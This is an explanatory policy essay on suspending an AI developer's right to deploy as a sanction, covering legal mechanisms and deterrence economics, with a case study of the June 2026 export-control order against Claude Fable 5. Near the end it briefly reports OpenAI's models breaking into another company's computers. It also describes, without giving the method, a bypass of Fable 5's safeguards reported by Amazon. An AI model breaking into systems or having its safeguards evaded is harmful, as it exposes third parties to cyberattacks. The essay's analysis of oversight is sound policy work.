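# Suspending an AI developer's right to deploy as a sanction after serious harm

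## What suspending an AI developer's right to deploy would mean

A suspension of an AI developer's right to deploy is a government order that temporarily forbids the company to make its AI models available to people outside it. Deployment includes running a chatbot for the public, selling other businesses access to a model over the internet, and publishing a model for download, but not internal use by the company's own staff. Governments have long had the power to stop airlines, banks and other firms from operating, and they could do the same to an AI developer after a serious accident, alongside fines and lawsuits. The usual argument for suspension is that a developer that stands to lose its market for months may take more care before a release than one that expects a fine. Most of the evidence on how far this is true comes from industries other than AI.

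For example, a developer releases a model that criminals use to break into a hospital chain's computers, and patients die. Investigators conclude that the developer skipped a safety test required by law. A regulator then orders the developer not to deploy for 90 days, after which it may deploy again.

### Four kinds of ban

Several other measures take the model offline, as this 90-day ban does, but they do so for different reasons and should therefore end at different times.

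| Ban | Reason | What decides its length | In the hospital case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive order | A present danger | How long the danger lasts | The regulator takes the model offline the morning after the attack, before anyone knows who was at fault, because other hospitals may be next |
| Corrective order | A fault the developer can repair | How long the repair takes | The model stays offline until the developer has run the missing test and shown that its safeguards hold |
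| Punitive suspension | Past conduct | The gravity of the harm or the fault | The ban lasts 90 days, even if the developer repairs everything in the first week |
| Revocation | The developer is unfit to hold a permission | No end date | The developer loses its permission and must apply for a new one or close |

US aviation makes similar distinctions. On a page archived in 2004, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained that it suspends a certificate for a fixed number of days to discipline the violator and deter others in a similar position. It suspends a certificate indefinitely, until the holder shows that it meets the required standards. It revokes a certificate when the FAA decides that the holder is no longer qualified.

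The FAA's enforcement order (November 2022 text) also bars the agency from using its emergency powers to punish, such as by imposing fixed-period suspensions. If a pilot refuses a re-examination after an incident, for instance, the agency's lawyers may suspend the certificate immediately for the refusal, but they must use a separate notice to seek any penalty for the rules the pilot broke. Under the order, the lawyers also reconsider an emergency revocation if they have been slow and the company has meanwhile replaced the managers at fault. This makes sense only if the revocation is meant to address a present danger, since replacing managers does not undo a past offense. A pilot or mechanic who loses a certificate by emergency order can usually reapply after a year.

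For AI, the distinction matters because a preventive order can fall on a developer that did nothing wrong, while a reckless developer that fixes the problem quickly may be allowed to deploy again within days. Other developers therefore learn little from the length of such an order about how severely carelessness is punished. Yet the main recent proposals are preventive or corrective. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that an agency could forbid a developer to deploy further models until it corrects its violations. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the US Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. Neither proposal includes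 a fixed suspension that would continue after the danger has passed and the developer has corrected the fault.

An older paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to proposing a punishment. It suggests that authorities could deny market access in particularly egregious cases of non-compliance and harm, but does not say for how long.

### What a suspension has to settle

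In the hospital case, harm triggers the suspension. A legislature could instead make the trigger a broken rule or a finding of danger. Deaths are hard to dispute, which favors a harm trigger, but the developer can more easily dispute causation, since a criminal chose the target and another company's model might have helped just as well. Harm also depends on luck. If two developers skip the same test and only one has a disaster, a harm trigger applies only to that developer, while a rule-based trigger applies to both.

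Anthropic would base remedies on violations, so a developer could face one before anyone was harmed, either because it never published its required risk report or because its independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, is a present or impending risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anderljung and colleagues describe an egregious case in which a company repeatedly releases models that could aid cybercriminals, billions of dollars in damage follow, and the company breaks mandated standards and ignores explicit instructions from its regulator throughout. A trigger that required all of these conditions would seldom apply.

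A ban can cover one model or the whole company. A developer could escape a ban on one model by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The FRONTIER Act addresses this. Unless an order provides otherwise, it extends to any model made by modifying the banned model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and to later models trained in substantial part on the banned model's outputs. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors. Renaming a model would not get around a firm-wide ban, but such a ban would also stop products that had nothing to do with the accident. An order under the bill may also be narrower, covering only certain users, purposes or channels of access.

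"May not deploy" is also ambiguous between existing services and new releases, and the two readings give very different penalties. If the order stops existing services, customers immediately lose a tool they rely on, and the developer loses revenue. If it stops only new releases, customers notice little and the harmful model keeps running. The effect on the developer then depends on its release schedule. Ninety days without a release could let a competitor take the lead, or could have no effect if the developer had no release planned. Anthropic puts the ban on further models first and keeps restrictions on already-deployed models for extreme cases. Where a developer has published a model's weights, stopping the existing service may be impossible anyway. As Smith (2024) pointed out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, anyone can download and modify such a model, and an order to the developer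 does not recall the copies.

A ban on deployment alone would still let the developer use the model internally to test it, write software and build its successor. Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies use models internally and test them on a small scale before wide release, and that a company might never release some models, preferring to sell what it makes with them. Such models could have large effects without being deployed in the ordinary sense. Smith adds that a model could be stolen from a poorly secured computing cluster while still in training. Extending the ban to internal use, as the FRONTIER Act permits, would address some of these problems, but it could also hinder repairs, since engineers usually need to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. A punitive suspension that doesn't cover internal use gives the developer 90 days to prepare a stronger release.

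A suspension can be open-ended or last a fixed number of days. A fixed term requires a scale for setting its length. The FAA's guidance for punitive cases starts with the severity of the violation and then culpability, takes a range of sanctions from a table, and adjusts for mitigating and aggravating factors. No comparable scale exists for AI, so the 90 days in the example are arbitrary. The FRONTIER Act also uses 90 days, but to limit how long the government may rely on an old finding of danger rather than to measure guilt. Under the Act, a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew the final order only on a new finding of danger.

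The last choice is how the ban ends. If a 90-day ban simply expires, a developer that has fixed nothing can deploy again on day 91. If the ban ends only when the developer meets stated conditions (conditional release), the developer has a reason to fix the problem, but it cannot tell its customers when it will be back, and the timing depends heavily on how fast the regulator checks the work. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to state the criteria for lifting it and gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a developer's application. A legislature could also combine the two, banning deployment for 90 days as punishment and then allowing it only once the developer proves it has fixed the problem. The FAA sometimes agreed not to impose part of a suspension or fine if a company took safety steps beyond the legal minimum, and imposed that part if the company did not follow through.

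### Licenses and orders

The phrase "right to deploy" suggests a permission that someone granted and can take back, like an airline's operating certificate or a bank's license. Most AI developers have no such permission, because they don't need a general license to release a model. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary testing framework and specified that its provisions do not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. A government therefore needs either a licensing system or a separate power to issue orders before it can suspend a developer.

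Anderljung and colleagues made an early and detailed case for licensing in 2023. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim. They proposed that governments might require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly a second license to develop one. By a frontier model they meant a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety. They compared licensing models to regulating drugs, which companies may sell only after proper testing. A developer would keep its deployment license only as long as it complied with a set of safety standards, so a regulator could suspend the license if the developer stopped complying. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI, where other approaches looked inadequate, and they feared that imposing it on the models of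 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

They also noted in passing that a license could attach either to the activity or to the company. The choice matters a lot for suspension, because suspending a license for one model takes that model off the market, while suspending a company's license stops everything the license covers.

Smith, a policy analyst at RAND writing on the legal site Lawfare, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training, and deployment) and shows that a government could license any of them. A single license could come before development and carry conditions throughout. Separate licenses could cover each stage, so that Microsoft would need one for its data centers and OpenAI, which trained its models there, would need one to train and another to deploy. Or the law could require only a deployment license but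 make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. Smith was writing about how to obtain licenses and said almost nothing about losing them, but suspending each kind would have a different effect. Suspending the data-center license would stop every developer that trains in the building, including those with no part in the accident. Suspending the training license would delay the developer's next model but leave the harmful one on sale. Only suspending the deployment license would come close to the 90-day penalty.

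The alternative is a power to issue orders against companies that never needed permission to deploy. Anderljung and colleagues gave a precedent from finance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar a person from serving as a director or officer of a publicly traded company, although these roles don't require a license.

Sources disagree about whether US law already contains such a power over AI models. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, looked for one and concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation. They listed export-control rules among the more promising partial substitutes, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used those rules to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described the probable mechanism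 as a letter that immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. The government thus creates the need for permission and the ban in one step, rather than requiring permission first and withdrawing it later. A Harvard Law Review blog essay doubts that these rules cover access to a model that stays on the company's own servers. If they don't, the Commerce Department lacked the power to order the withdrawal under them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such pressure now amounts to licensing without a statute, and calls on Congress to set rules for any temporary restriction, including court review.

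Developers disagree about whether anyone should hold this power. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block one.

Licensing seems a better basis for punishment than a power to issue orders. A licensed developer has accepted written standards in advance and filed evidence that it meets them, so a regulator can point to the condition the developer broke. If the government can only issue orders, it may have to establish after the accident what the developer should have done. Clear duties in a statute could reduce this problem without any license.

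### Proportionality

A government that has the power to suspend a developer's right to deploy still has to decide whether a suspension is proportionate. It asks first whether the suspension would work, then whether a milder measure would be enough, and finally whether the drawbacks are in keeping with the benefits. Effectiveness comes first because a measure that doesn't work can't justify even a small drawback.

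Whether a ban works depends on its purpose. In the hospital case, a preventive order works if the attackers need this particular model, and fails if they have a downloaded copy or can switch to another company's product. A punitive suspension works only if it changes what developers do before they release a model, and stopping the attackers is not evidence of that.

A milder measure might be a fine, a ban on new releases only, or the loss of access for one group of users. In aviation, the board that hears appeals against the FAA may convert a suspension or revocation into a civil penalty (OpenJurist, *49 USC 44709*). However, suspension should be compared only with milder measures that achieve the same end. A large enough fine may deter as well as a suspension, but it will not take a dangerous model offline.

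The losses from a suspension are the hardest part to judge, because many of them fall on people who did nothing wrong. If the hospital chain's doctors use the suspended developer's models to read scans, the ban hurts the victims of the attack a second time. A regulator would have to weigh such losses against the harm the ban prevents, often quickly and on disputed facts. An article in War on the Rocks about the June 2026 order found no trusted, standard process for doing this in the United States.

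## How a suspension could deter, and how it could backfire

A punitive suspension can reduce harm in two ways. The threat of suspension may make developers more careful before a release (deterrence), and the suspension itself stops a dangerous developer from doing further harm while it lasts (incapacitation). These effects depend on different facts about the developer and its market, so a suspension that deters well may prevent little harm directly.

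### The deterrent value of a ban

The usual starting point is Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. If an offense brings someone an income Y, conviction has a probability p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, then the expected utility of the offense is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

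where U is the value the person places on a given amount of money. Raising either p or f lowers this sum and makes the offense less attractive.

A careless AI developer differs from Becker's offender in that it doesn't choose the disaster. It chooses how much to test, and testing changes the odds. The formula therefore needs a term for the effect of care. For a developer that looks only at expected profit,

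deterrent value = (chance of harm with haste − chance of harm with care) × q × C.

Here q is the chance, once harm has occurred, that investigators trace it to the developer and the regulator imposes a ban. C is the ban's cost to the developer, which equals the days lost times the daily profit margin, plus the value of the customers who never come back. The developer takes care if the deterrent value exceeds the gain from releasing early.

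Suppose a developer has a 4% chance of causing a disaster if it rushes a release and a 1% chance if it takes more care. (All the numbers are invented.) A quarter of disasters lead to a ban. The ban lasts 90 days and costs the developer $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion. Customers worth another $3 billion leave for good, so the total cost of the ban, C, is $4.8 billion. The deterrent value is then 3% × 25% × $4.8 billion, or $36 million. If an early release is worth $500 million, the developer still releases early. If each day of delay cost $20 million, the threat of the ban would justify less than two days of extra testing.

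Other chances and costs give these deterrent values:

| Cost of the ban | Ban follows 25% of disasters | Ban follows 50% | Ban follows 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4.8 billion | $36 million | $72 million | $144 million |
| $20 billion | $150 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| $70 billion | $525 million | $1.05 billion | $2.1 billion |

At the original cost, even a ban that followed every disaster would not outweigh the $500 million. It would have to cost about $17 billion to do so, or about $67 billion if it followed only a quarter of disasters. The main reason is that a developer that hurries has a 96% chance of avoiding any disaster, however strict the regulator is.

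A ban could still deter developers. They also face lawsuits, fines and damage to their reputation, and a further $36 million could change a close decision. Some developers, such as those with no close rival, may also gain much less from haste.

How much deterrence is desirable depends on the size of the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. If a disaster would cost society $20 billion, care saves 3% of that, or $600 million, which justifies a $500 million delay. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, care saves only $300 million, and forcing the developer to wait would over-deter. (The delay probably costs society less than $500 million, since some of that sum is business the developer would take from rivals.) The developer gives the harm its proper weight when q × C equals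 the harm, but in the example q × C is only $1.2 billion.

### When no ban is heavy enough

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, which limits how much any financial penalty can deter it. This limit was Shavell's main subject. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on its safety. If the AI developer in the example were worth only $3 billion, the $4.8 billion ban would count as a $3 billion loss, and its deterrent value would fall to $22.5 million. A ban would do little to deter a developer that expects to fail unless it releases first, because that developer has almost nothing to lose.

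An advantage of suspension over a fine is that it takes away some of a developer's future sales directly, without anyone having to collect money. Those sales may account for much of the developer's value, but it may be unable to borrow against them to pay a fine. *How to Punish a Corporation*, by van Rooij and Fine, reports that several US agencies have collected well under half of the fines they issued, and the Justice Department only 4%.

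Shavell also found that firms with limited assets take proper care more readily under a negligence rule, which makes them liable only if they were careless. Proper care then removes their liability altogether, whereas it only makes liability less likely under strict liability, where firms pay for any harm they cause. A ban reserved for careless developers would work similarly, because it would spare the careful developer even in the 1% of cases where disaster struck anyway. Care would therefore cut the risk of a ban from 4% to zero instead of to 1%, raising the deterrent value from $36 million to $48 million. This is an argument for requiring fault as well as harm before a punitive suspension.

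Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, used the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the chance of detection is so low that the fine needed to deter a crime exceeds the firm's wealth. If a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of conviction, only a fine of at least $12.5 million would deter it, which is more than it could pay. Coffee thought such cases realistic because companies can conceal most kinds of corporate crime, and the victims of a toxic product, for instance, often never learn that it harmed them. The AI developer in the example would be in the same trap if it were worth less than $67 billion. If a ban were certain to follow a disaster, only developers worth less than about $17 billion would be in it.

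Coffee also doubted that a penalty on the company reaches the people who make the decisions. A manager may face a 40% risk of getting the company convicted if he breaks a rule, but a 50% risk of being fired if he obeys it and misses his profit target. The company would probably want him to obey, but he has reason not to. At an AI developer, the manager could be a team leader whose promotion depends on a launch date. Coffee concluded that law enforcement has to punish both the company and the individuals.

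A penalty can also be so severe that nobody will impose it. Coffee observed that judges resist severe fines on companies because the losses reach shareholders, employees and customers who did nothing wrong. Even prosecutors held back when the maximum fine for a corporate antitrust violation was only $50,000 per count. Between 1967 and 1970, the Justice Department recommended that maximum in less than a third of the cases it won. Coffee imagined a company about to be fined $25 million warning politicians and union officials that it might have to close plants. If the penalty were the suspension of a widely used AI model, many of the protests would come from its users.

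In the formula, this means q falls as C rises. Suppose that lengthening the ban to a year raised its cost to $20 billion but cut the chance that it would be used from 25% to 5%. The deterrent value would fall from $36 million to $30 million.

### A rare ban behind milder measures

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid as an answer to this problem. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, moves up to warnings and then to civil and criminal penalties if the company doesn't respond, and reserves license suspension and revocation for the top. It seldom needs to suspend or revoke a license, because companies that know it could do so have a reason to cooperate earlier.

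In the example, the ban was too weak by a factor of about 14 as a punishment for harm, but it is strong enough to back a specific order. Suppose the regulator learns, before any accident, that the developer has skipped a test. It orders the developer to run the test or face the same $4.8 billion ban, and the delay still costs $500 million. The developer's risk of a ban no longer depends on whether a disaster happens, because the regulator can see whether it obeys. It should obey if it thinks refusal carries more than about a 10% chance of a ban ($500 million divided by $4.8 billion).

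The regulator must still be willing to impose the ban occasionally. If developers believe it would never take a popular model offline, they will put the chance of a ban below 10%, and the threat won't deter them. The regulator also has to find out about the skipped test, which requires inspections or mandatory reports.

Some evidence supports this kind of enforcement. Scholz (1997) reported that cooperative enforcement, with less frequent but more intensive punishment, reduced workplace injuries more than deterrence-oriented strategies did. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested a related scheme in a laboratory, moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines depending on whether they had complied before. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, which the researchers attributed to participants' limited rationality. Developers, too, may not all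 switch from refusing to complying at the 10% mark.

### Hidden incidents and abandoned releases

A heavy ban gives a developer a reason to hide its part in a disaster. Suppose it discovers privately that its model was involved. If it reports this, a ban follows with probability r and costs C. If it says nothing, the truth comes out with probability f, and the developer then suffers the ban and an extra penalty S for the cover-up. It does better by hiding the incident if

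f × (C + S) < r × C.

When f is smaller than r, this is the same as C > fS / (r − f). With invented values of 60% for r, 20% for f and $4.8 billion for S, hiding is cheaper than reporting once the ban costs more than $2.4 billion. If the ban costs $4.8 billion, the expected cost is $2.88 billion for reporting and $1.92 billion for hiding.

Lengthening the ban without also raising the cover-up penalty therefore makes hiding incidents more attractive, and hidden incidents lower q in the deterrence formula. Halving the ban for developers that report promptly would reduce the expected cost of reporting to $1.44 billion, making it less expensive than hiding. But the discount would also weaken deterrence, because a careless developer can plan on receiving it. Better investigation raises f without weakening deterrence.

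Van Rooij and Fine cite research showing that companies can easily hide violations and that more enforcement can lead to more evasion. Concealment may start well below senior management. Coffee described a chemical company that dumped mercury into the Niagara River. The immediate motive seems to have been a plant manager's fear that the company would close his obsolete plant rather than pay to upgrade it. He also noted that engineers devoted to a project may suppress negative safety findings. A team that fears a ban on its model could keep bad results from its own executives, even if the company would receive a lighter sanction for reporting them.

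A developer can also avoid the risk of a ban by not releasing a model at all. If harm alone triggers the ban, even a careful developer faces an expected cost of 1% × 25% × $4.8 billion, or $12 million. It will drop any release that would earn less than this after the cost of precautions. That's often the right outcome, since the release may do more harm than good, but the developer considers only its own profit. A model for rural clinics might earn the developer $10 million and bring its users another $300 million in benefits. With a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster, its expected harm is $200 million, so society would gain from the release, but the developer would still drop it. Banning only careless developers would avoid this, provided the regulator can reliably tell who was careful.

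A regulator cannot assume that a severe but unlikely ban discourages useful releases to the same extent as a lighter, more likely one. Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) identified cases in which the probability of a sanction and its size have opposite effects on compliance, violations and whether people take part in the activity.

Innocent developers may suffer as well. In one of Coffee's examples, a company faces a $30 million claim that has only a 10% chance of success, and rationally settles for $2.5 million. After the US government charged the main makers of cardboard boxes with price-fixing in 1978, most of them settled the private lawsuits that followed, for an estimated $310 million. Two of the largest pleaded not guilty and were acquitted. By the reasoning in Coffee's example, a blameless developer with a 10% chance of a $4.8 billion ban would accept conditions that cost it up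 to $480 million.

### Preventing harm by stopping the developer

A ban can prevent harm even if no developer considered it beforehand. Shavell (2015), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, notes that successful deterrence may require a fairly high probability of sanctions, whereas incapacitation can bring benefits however low the probability is. He was writing about imprisoning people, but the point carries over to companies, because a ban on one dangerous developer prevents some harm even if the regulator misses ten others.

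The amount depends on where the customers go:

harm avoided = expected harm per day × days of the ban × (1 − displacement).

Displacement is the share of the developer's business that moves to equally risky suppliers. Researchers have measured such shifts among students at US colleges that lost federal student aid. Suppose a developer's models cause an expected $4 million of harm a day. A 90-day ban avoids $360 million of harm if nobody switches, but $144 million if 60% of the business moves to equally risky suppliers. If that 60% moves instead to suppliers that are half as risky, the ban avoids $252 million. If they are twice as risky, the ban adds $72 million of harm.

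A suspension deters more when customers can easily switch to another developer, because they leave quickly and may never return. But they take their risky uses to the new developer, so the suspension prevents little harm while it lasts.

In a 1987 model of incapacitation, Shavell concluded that the state should hold an offender for as long as the harm he would be expected to do if free exceeds the cost of imprisonment. For a suspension of an AI developer, the regulator would compare the harm avoided each day ($1.6 million with 60% displacement) with that day's losses to customers and others.

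Legal scholars disagree about whether incapacitation is a good reason to punish companies. Thomas (2019), in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, argues that it should be a core one. Prosecutors and courts often try to reform companies through compliance programs, but he considers these intricate and of doubtful effect, and thinks a clear prohibition is easier to impose and monitor. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter (*William Robert Thomas on Rehabilitating Corporate Retribution and Incapacitation*), he gave the example of a BP refinery in Texas where 30 people had died in five incidents. BP spent about $2 billion on compliance reforms without success, but the refinery became much safer after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill forced BP to sell it to a competitor. The example supports a ban less than it may seem to, because the refinery kept running. In the formula's terms, all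 of the business moved to another supplier, which happened to be safer.

Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Incapacitation*, replied that stopping a company's business costs innocent employees their jobs and hurts customers and creditors, while reform preserves the useful parts of the company. His examples include the audit firm Arthur Andersen. He agreed that prohibitions are easier to monitor but took this as a reason for caution: "The hangman's task is always easier than the social worker's." He also saw no reason to expect that officials who struggle to design reforms would be better at identifying which companies will reoffend. Thomas accepts that a prohibition can make a company collapse, but told Corporate Crime Reporter that such fears are greatly exaggerated.

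Diamantis would make incapacitation a goal in itself only for companies so corrupt that neither punishment nor reform could change them. Otherwise he accepts it as a means to deter or reform. He thinks time limits make no sense if the only purpose is to incapacitate, since a company dangerous enough to ban should stay banned. That is too strong when a developer's fault can be repaired, because a corrective order is then enough. But he is right that a fixed term needs another justification, and for a 90-day punitive suspension it would have to be mainly deterrence. He also worries about jobs and customers, though this concern has less force against a ban that the company can survive.

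### Certainty and severity

In the deterrence formula, doubling the chance of a ban has the same effect as doubling its cost, but real decision-makers may not treat the two alike. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity, although he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. Coffee argued that a heavy but unlikely penalty will frighten a manager who dislikes risk but not one who enjoys it. He cited experiments in which businesspeople made riskier decisions in small groups than alone, and companies make most of their decisions in small groups. If this holds for AI developers, an unlikely ban will deter them less than its expected cost suggests.

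Van Rooij and Fine conclude from research on street crime that raising the chance of punishment matters far more than making punishment harsher, and that punishment may deter only above some threshold of certainty. Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment that people perceive, and offenders, including companies, often know little about how the authorities enforce the law. A suspension that other developers barely notice would therefore do little to deter them.

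The evidence on companies is poorer. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies and could draw no conclusion about punitive sanctions such as arrests and fines. Regulatory measures such as inspections had mixed effects on companies, while using several measures at once had a small but consistent effect. The review rated the evidence as low in quality, and older studies, which may have had weaker designs, were more likely to find an effect. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies and reached a similar view. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred companies consistently.

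Scholz reported that US plants became safer after workplace safety inspectors penalized them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. This is a problem for suspension, whose main attraction as a deterrent is its severity. The result may not carry over, since a ban on a company's main product is far more severe than an ordinary safety fine. Still, the research gives more support to a suspension that backs up regular inspections, warnings and fines than to one that stands alone.

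## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a suspension without harm, and harms without suspension

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline for almost three weeks over a reported weakness in one model's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Because the order was preventive, it provides little evidence about how developers respond to punishment, but it gives some idea of how a ban affects a developer and its customers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers, and no government stopped OpenAI from deploying.

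### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

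On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

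At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice" (quoted in News Times, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

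On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

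### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest public defense of the order. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon to be serious. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic answered that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the bypass.

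Anthropic thought the weakness was minor. It gave the same tasks to other models, and less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic has a stake in this result, but some outside specialists took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, a group of cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that many of them used other models every day to look for security flaws.

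Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

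The two sides may have had different dangers in mind. The ban prevented very little if the danger was the reported technique, because attackers could get the same help from other models, but it could have prevented a lot if the danger was that someone would soon find a much broader bypass and reach abilities that no other public model had. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, which fits the second reading. But the technical fix that preceded Fable 5's return was aimed at the first danger, the one technique Amazon had reported.

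### The order as a precedent

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

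The department had also long held that using software over the internet is not an export, and companies relied on its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 to that effect. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

One possible reply is that giving a user access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the user can ask it enough questions to train a copy from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from the program.

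No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It argued that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers' firm in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A punitive suspension of 90 days could also end before a court ruled on it, unless the law provided for fast review.

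There was also little procedure. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends chip exporters private letters of this kind about particular customers, but it had never sent one this broad. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody objected. The letter came less than four and a half hours after the 1 p.m. call.

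It was also unclear what would end the ban. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the weakness. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official had told Axios the model must stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. The first condition makes the ban a corrective order, while under the second Anthropic could only wait. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

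Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lutnick described the deal similarly and added that Anthropic would report malicious activity.

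Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for bypasses. Under the proposal, a bypass's severity depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful in June. Based on Anthropic's test results, the reported technique would have scored low on the first criterion, and the government would have had to explain why it was acting anyway.

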